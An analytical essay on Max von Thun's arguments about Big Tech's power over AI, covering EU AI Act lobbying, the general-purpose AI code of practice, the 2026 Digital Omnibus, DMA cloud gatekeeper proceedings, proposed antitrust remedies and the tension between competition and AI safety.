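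*UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes why the UK authority decided in May 2024 not to review Microsoft's partnership with Mistral as a merger. Microsoft would hold less than 1% of Mistral's shares, with no board seat or special veto, and Mistral could still use other clouds and sell its models elsewhere. These terms were much looser than those OpenAI had with Microsoft at the time.

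The relationship has since partly reversed. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement under which Microsoft will use computing capacity that Mistral is building in Europe. Dastin reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, that Microsoft took no new stake in Mistral. The companies didn't disclose the deal's exact value, according to New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026).

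In 2023 von Thun told Corporate Europe Observatory that Europe would more likely end up with "European applications built on top of American foundation models". He was too pessimistic about Mistral, which still builds its own models and now also rents out computers. But Mistral uses Nvidia's chips, and Microsoft, an investor, is now also a very large customer.

### Innovation or regulation

The campaign to exempt foundation models assumed that Europe had to choose between innovation and regulation, which von Thun called a false choice in his AI Now chapter. He argued that strict safety rules could earn the public trust AI needs to be widely used, and that tough antitrust enforcement could make room for European companies to grow. He also saw a role for subsidies, public procurement, and spending on infrastructure and education. He considered "competitiveness" a reasonable goal but thought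 powerful companies were redefining it to mean less regulation. His point about trust is plausible, but he gave no evidence that people use AI more where the rules are stricter.

The case against von Thun is mostly about the cost of compliance. Complying with a law requires lawyers, documentation and testing, and much of this costs about the same whether a company has 20 employees or 200,000. The European AI Forum (2025) argued that EU rules on transparency, data and cybersecurity were holding back European startups and small firms. Having many separate laws adds to the work. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, described a "complex jungle of EU data regulations" and thought a later plan to merge several of them seemed like a good idea, although those laws had little effect on data markets.

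Von Thun can't easily dismiss the worry about small firms, because he gave a similar warning in 2023. He differs from the critics mainly in wanting to add antitrust to the regulation rather than cut it.

The cost argument is also weaker for foundation models than for the rest of the Act. *Byte by byte* cites an October 2023 estimate by The Future Society, an AI governance group, that only about ten providers would fall into the strictest tier then under discussion, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The high-risk rules, by contrast, may apply to small firms, such as one that sells recruitment software.

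### The code of practice

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties it explains are legally binding, which makes it firmer than the voluntary commitments von Thun dismissed in 2023.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model developers got their own workshops with the heads of the drafting groups. In the larger meetings, other participants couldn't unmute themselves or post comments, and they had to send questions in advance. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

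The strongest evidence of influence is in the drafts. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones, and the third draft did this. The drafters also softened the copyright chapter, requiring developers only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about other people's datasets instead of checking them for copyright problems. This doesn't prove that pressure caused these changes, because the companies had argued that the earlier draft went beyond the Act, and the drafters may have agreed. Dawn reported in July 2025 that EU officials denied that industry had watered the code down.

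The companies also had some leverage, because a code that the main developers refused to sign would have been nearly worthless. Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. The US government sent the Commission a letter calling the code too burdensome. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

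The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, two months late, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Google signed after all, as did Amazon and Microsoft, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Von Thun seems to have said little in public about the code, but its drafting fits his 2023 argument better than the fight over the Act does.

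### The Digital Omnibus

Companies were also asking the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act. It refused in July 2025, for the time being, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported. Four months later, it proposed a delay itself in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law.

Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also saw the influence of American tech giants in the omnibus. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* collects responses in which Apple, TikTok and several trade bodies reject Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about their lobbying.

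Like Big Tech, smaller companies wanted changes, and the European AI Forum had asked for simpler rules on their behalf a month before the proposal. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is hard to prove that a product meets unfinished standards. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's note, explains that companies were worried about the lack of technical standards and guidelines.

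Before the proposal was published, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, a joint statement by 127 organisations, warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The Open Markets Institute signed it, but von Thun didn't sign in his own name, and he seems to have said little about the changes to the AI Act. The argument closest to his came from the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, which warned that looser rules could entrench foreign tech companies in markets they already dominate.

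Negotiators reached a deal on the AI part of the package on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and national governments on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. It came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records. The main changes were:

- **High-risk AI:** the rules for standalone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery.
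- **New bans:** these include "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.
- **Enforcement:** the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, got a wider role, as Orrick's *Digital Omnibus Finalizes 8 Compliance Changes* (2026) explains. The date for its full enforcement powers stayed at 2 August 2026.

The biggest beneficiaries of the delay were therefore companies that sell or use high-risk systems, which include Big Tech but also many European lenders, employers and software firms. Foundation model developers, whose duties had caused the fight in 2023, gained much less.

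Hardly anyone was satisfied with the changes. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry complaining that deregulation was too slow and digital rights groups that it went too far. The civil liberties group ECNL, in *AI Omnibus* (2026), acknowledged that negotiators had rejected some of the most dangerous proposals but said the law still rolled back protections. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, Brussels has mostly bought time. The Commission's next step is a wider review of all its digital rules, according to a briefing by the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), so the lobbying will probably continue.

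### Extinction as a distraction

Von Thun's 2023 essay also accused the companies of distracting lawmakers with "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction". Corporate Europe Observatory similarly argued that talk of existential risk gave companies access to political leaders and drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. For example, biased algorithms had led to thousands of people in the Netherlands, the UK and Australia being falsely accused of benefit fraud.

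Some leading researchers disagree that the risk is improbable. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, have both warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI. They may be wrong, but von Thun gave no argument for his own estimate, and a company's wish to distract lawmakers would not be evidence for or against the danger.

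The companies probably also didn't use warnings about extinction mainly as a distraction. If they had, they should have had little objection to rules for the most dangerous models, which follow naturally from those warnings, but they lobbied against them. In October 2023 Google asked negotiators to reject the special tier for the most advanced models. Microsoft asked them to delete the references to independent experts, which would have weakened outside checks on safety. A participant in drafting the code told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had opposed external evaluation there too.

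The best evidence for von Thun's side is the change to the code's list of risks. The second draft required developers to address dangers such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and the third draft made addressing discrimination optional, as Google and Microsoft had asked. A present harm did become a lower priority, while extreme risks kept theirs. But the two companies got this change by arguing that the code went beyond the Act and would stifle innovation, and the drafters could have required developers to test for both discrimination and extreme risks.

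## 2024 to 2026: Proposed remedies and the turn to European dependence

Von Thun's 2023 essay called for tougher competition enforcement and public investment in AI. A year later, he and Hanley worked out the competition policy in detail. They thought governments already had many of the powers they needed, but had to use them before the tech giants' hold on AI became permanent. Von Thun and Hanley expected four kinds of harm and proposed remedies for each.

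| Expected harm | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring one's own products (self-preferencing) | A cloud provider promotes its own AI model over its rivals' models | Abuse-of-dominance cases, rules set in advance, separation |
| Exploiting dependent customers | A cloud provider charges high fees to customers who move their data elsewhere | Rules set in advance, equal terms for all customers, data portability |
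| Restricting access | A cloud provider slows down a rival lab's computing | Fair-access duties, interoperability |
| Neutralising rivals through partnerships | A tech giant hires most of a lab's staff | Stronger merger control, the law on anticompetitive agreements |

Regulators in the UK, France and the Netherlands had already found some of these practices in cloud computing: excessive "egress fees" for moving data out, discounts for favoured customers, and technical limits that made it hard to switch provider. Von Thun and Hanley had no example from cloud computing of a company cutting off a rival lab, and admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether the practice would become common.

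They expected consumers to suffer as well. In their account, Facebook began to exploit its users' data aggressively only after it had beaten its main competitor, MySpace.

The traditional remedy is an abuse of dominance case, in which an authority has to prove that a company dominates a market and has abused its position. This can take years. The European Commission investigated Google from 2010 to 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the appeals lasted until September 2024. Such a slow case would do little good in AI, where a leading model may lose its place within months.

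Von Thun and Hanley therefore wanted to rely more on rules set in advance, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). Under this law, the Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service, such as an app store. A list of bans and duties then applies to that service, without the Commission having to prove harm to competition each time. But in 2024 the Commission hadn't designated any cloud provider, even though the DMA covered cloud computing, and the law didn't list foundation models. Von Thun and Hanley wanted the Commission to close both gaps quickly.

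Von Thun and Hanley's fair-access duty would work like the old rules for telephone companies, which had to serve every customer on similar terms. It would cancel out deals that give one lab better access to computing than others. Portability rules would let customers take their data to another provider, and interoperability rules would require rival services to work together. They also suggested lowering the EU's threshold for merger review to the UK's standard of "material influence", and wanted authorities to count mass hiring and large transfers of data as possible signs of control.

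### Conduct orders and separation

Amazon could engage in self-preferencing in AI through Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several developers, including Amazon itself and Anthropic. Suppose an insurer already keeps its records on Amazon's cloud and wants a model to summarise claims. Amazon could show its own models first, discount them when bought with storage, or run them on faster chips. Another lab might then lose the sale even if its model was better.

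An authority could respond with a conduct order requiring Amazon to treat all models alike. It would then have to check Amazon's rankings, discounts and allocation of chips, probably for years. If a rival's model ran slowly, inspectors would have to work out whether Amazon had held it back or was short of chips. Amazon would still profit from favouring its own models, so it would keep looking for ways around the order.

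Structural separation would require Amazon to sell its cloud business. The new company would have no model of its own to favour, so the authority would have much less to monitor.

Von Thun and Hanley preferred separation mainly because they considered conduct remedies "easy to evade" and too slow to keep up with changing markets. In 2013, for example, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a promise to offer Windows users a choice of browsers. Critics also accused Google of failing to comply with the shopping decision. Besides the sale of cloud businesses, von Thun and Hanley suggested separating foundation models from operating systems, and chips from cloud services.

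EU law makes structural remedies difficult to impose in antitrust cases. The Commission can impose one only if no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Von Thun and Hanley accepted that the EU might have to change the law.

Separation would also leave some problems unsolved. An independent Amazon cloud business could still sign an exclusive deal with one lab, which is partly why von Thun and Hanley wanted to stop separated businesses from recombining. It would also remain the largest cloud provider, with customers who find it expensive to leave, so someone would still have to regulate its fees.

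Von Thun and Hanley don't discuss the drawbacks of separation. They complain that a company with both chips and a cloud can design each to work best with the other, but doing so may also make computing faster and cheaper for customers. If regulators had barred cloud companies from making chips, Google might not have developed its TPUs, and Nvidia might have even less competition today. Encompass' *Digital sovereignty starts with cloud customer choice* argues more generally that vertical integration can help competition, especially when it makes services work together better.

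Splitting cloud businesses from Big Tech could also reduce investment. Big Tech can pay for data centres out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping, while an independent cloud company would have to use its own earnings or raise money from investors. Amazon's cloud business is probably big enough to do this, but a smaller one might cut back. A long legal fight over a break-up could delay spending at all the cloud businesses involved.

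The case for separating chips from clouds therefore looks weak. The case for separating clouds from models is stronger, but a cloud provider also has commercial reasons to offer its rivals' models, since customers who can't find the model they want may go elsewhere. It seems sensible to try conduct rules first and reserve separation for companies that repeatedly break them.

### What the European Commission has done

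So far the Commission has also chosen conduct rules. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced three investigations on 18 November. Two would decide whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should become gatekeepers under the DMA. The third would examine whether the DMA's rules can deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud.

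On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, it should designate both companies' cloud services under the DMA. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) explains that neither service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied instead on their long-standing lead, the cost of switching and the size of their investments. It also found that their AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that they seemed to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. Von Thun and Hanley had made a similar argument in 2024.

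*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to make the decision final that month, although the date could slip. The Commission appears not to have made a final decision by early December. Once it was final, the companies would have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10% of global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches.

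Von Thun called the preliminary view "a major step in the right direction" in the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*. He also wanted an investigation of Google's cloud, because regulating only its two larger rivals could give Google an unfair advantage. He acknowledged that the DMA couldn't fix every problem in the market. But his colleague George Colville argued in a brief summarised by the Open Markets Institute that designation would probably make little difference unless the EU updated the DMA's rules.

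Colville has a point, because EU lawmakers mostly had consumer platforms in mind when they wrote the DMA. In the Bedrock example, the DMA's ban on favouring one's own products in rankings could stop Amazon from listing its models first, but it is less clear that the ban would stop Amazon from giving those models faster chips.

Critics of designation start from the same mismatch. *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that the Commission has confused being large with being a gatekeeper. These would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative evidence, and the Commission has to prove that each cloud is an important gateway between businesses and their users. That isn't obvious, because people who buy insurance online don't choose the insurer's cloud provider and usually don't know which one it is, whereas they have to go through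 an app store to get an app. This is a good argument that the DMA is the wrong law for the cloud, but it doesn't rebut the evidence that business customers find it hard to leave their provider.

AWS raised a different objection, telling Stan that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. AWS has an interest in saying so, but the two laws do overlap, since both deal with switching.

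The DMA fits AI assistants better, because people reach them through phones, search engines and apps. Google is already a gatekeeper for Android and search, so the Commission could issue orders in 2026 on access to Android and Google's search data without a new designation. The Open Markets Institute supported the orders, saying that without them the 60% of Europeans who use Android would have only Gemini as an assistant built into the phone itself. It also expected Google to use its search data to gain an unfair advantage in developing AI.

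The Commission is using ordinary competition law against Meta. In early 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that Meta may have abused a dominant position by excluding other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp. It planned to impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply while a case continues. Von Thun and Hanley had recommended using such measures more actively and had warned that the owners of messaging services could restrict rival chatbots. The finding is only preliminary, but the case is some evidence for von Thun's distribution argument, because a platform owner may be able to keep out even popular assistants.

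The Commission's draft merger guidelines, also from 2026, got a more mixed response. The Open Markets Institute welcomed them as a major and overdue modernisation, but von Thun and Claire Lavin argued that the draft was biased in favour of scale and that its treatment of efficiencies gave large companies more ways to get a merger approved. Neither the praise nor the criticism has much to do with AI partnerships. Guidelines explain how the Commission judges a merger but can't change the legal definition of one, so they wouldn't have brought Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under review.

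The Commission also hasn't added foundation models to the DMA. Its first review of the law found no current need to revise it, according to *Digital Markets Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Open Markets Institute reported that von Thun accused the Commission of "insisting on business as usual". Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA* notes that the Commission may still designate some AI services as virtual assistants or create a new category for them.

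The Commission has probably lost little by waiting. Many companies now develop competitive models, so a model is a poor candidate for gatekeeper rules. A popular assistant that determines which apps and shops its users see would be a much better candidate.

### From monopoly to dependence on foreign companies

Von Thun's writing on the cloud has gradually focused more on Europe's dependence on American companies. In the Financial Times article *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, he argued that the cloud now resembles a public utility, since people depend on it to pay taxes or look up medical results. He used the same comparison in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, a response to a planned EU law. He said Europe wouldn't hand its power grid to three foreign companies, so it shouldn't do so with computing.

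The fullest version is a policy brief from February 2026. Von Thun and Colville, in *Taming the Hyperscalers*, argued that supporting European cloud companies wouldn't work unless the EU also broke Big Tech's hold on the market. Among other things, they proposed:

- gatekeeper status for AWS and Azure, and an investigation of Google's cloud;
- a duty to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
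- a central EU body to oversee the dominant cloud providers;
- a move towards full separation of the cloud businesses from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or at least functional separation, in which the parent company keeps the business but has to run it independently.

A remedy for concentration may do nothing about dependence. If Amazon sold AWS, the new company would still be American and subject to American law. Even with ten competing American cloud companies to choose from, Europe would be just as dependent. A European cloud monopoly would reduce that dependence but leave the market without competition. Von Thun wants to solve both problems, which helps explain why he objected to the draft merger guidelines' preference for scale. That preference could help build European giants. But solving both is harder, because European cloud companies may need to be very large to compete with Amazon.

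In March 2026, von Thun and Audrey Stienon, who runs the institute's work on industrial policy, turned to that subject in *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*. Industrial policy is the subsidies and other support governments use to develop particular industries. They criticised governments for treating AI as a global race to be won, because money spent on winning may strengthen corporate control of the technology and weaken the democratic values the spending is supposed to defend. They wanted industrial policy to strengthen "democratic economic governance" and protect the public interest. This goes further than the 2024 roadmap, which was mostly about making markets competitive. Public money gives governments more leverage than antitrust does, because they can attach conditions to it before a company becomes dominant.

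The institute expanded its European work in 2026 by launching Open Markets Institute Europe, with an advisory council of experts, technologists and former policymakers. On 27 August it started a newsletter, The Nexus. In *Welcome to the Nexus*, published in the first issue, von Thun (2026) wrote that Europe had become dangerously reliant on foreign companies and states, above all the United States and China. His examples included restrictions on access to American AI models, China's export controls on rare earths, Elon Musk's use of X to influence European politics, and the French billionaire Vincent Bolloré's use of his media empire.

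Von Thun blamed many of Europe's problems on the extreme concentration of power in a few individuals and companies. He also recognised the problem of barriers within the European market, citing an IMF estimate that they amount to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. These barriers make it hard for a French or German startup to grow across Europe. Big Tech didn't create them, and they would remain if the EU broke up every American cloud company, so concentration seems to be only part of the explanation for Europe's weakness in technology.

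In late 2026 the Open Markets Institute also published a report arguing that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. The institute presented the report as its own work and didn't name von Thun as an author.

### Competition and safety

More competition could also make AI more dangerous. A lab that delays a release to test it more carefully may lose customers to a less careful rival. With more labs near the frontier, it is more likely that one will neglect safety and others will follow. Governments would also have more companies to inspect.

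Von Thun and Hanley said little about this problem in 2024. They wrote that weaker competition would leave consumers with fewer options that put "their privacy and safety first". This makes sense for harms that customers notice, such as misuse of their data, but less so when the danger falls on other people. A company that buys a model to write software has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help with cyberattacks. Von Thun and Hanley also argued, rightly, that open models let outside researchers check for problems such as bias, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

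Von Thun and Stienon come closer to an answer because they reject the idea of a race. If governments stopped treating AI as a contest between countries, they would have less reason to sacrifice safety rules to win it. But Von Thun and Stienon direct their criticism at governments, and companies would still compete for customers and investment.

Two of the roadmap's remedies could hinder safety. The first is the fair-access duty. If authorities extended it to AI models, a developer might have to offer a new model to everyone on the same terms, and a strict duty could rule out cautious releases like that of Anthropic's Mythos models.

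The other is the law on anticompetitive agreements. Von Thun and Hanley wanted to use it against AI partnerships and listed "coordinating output and technological development" among the harms it should prevent. An agreement between labs to slow down while they tested dangerous capabilities would also coordinate technological development. Authorities could make safety exceptions in both cases, but they would have to ensure that companies didn't use them as a pretext for shutting out rivals.

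The objection is weaker as a defence of today's market. The leading labs already race each other, largely with Big Tech's money, and a smaller group of very rich companies might race just as hard. Such a group could also resist regulation more easily, as von Thun warned in 2023.

Much of his programme would have little effect on the race anyway. Lower fees for moving data, or a choice of assistants on Android, would mainly change who sells AI to whom. Measures that give new labs cheap access to the computing needed for frontier models carry a greater risk. Governments could reduce it by requiring safety tests before granting access, which would fit von Thun and Stienon's view that public support should serve the public interest.
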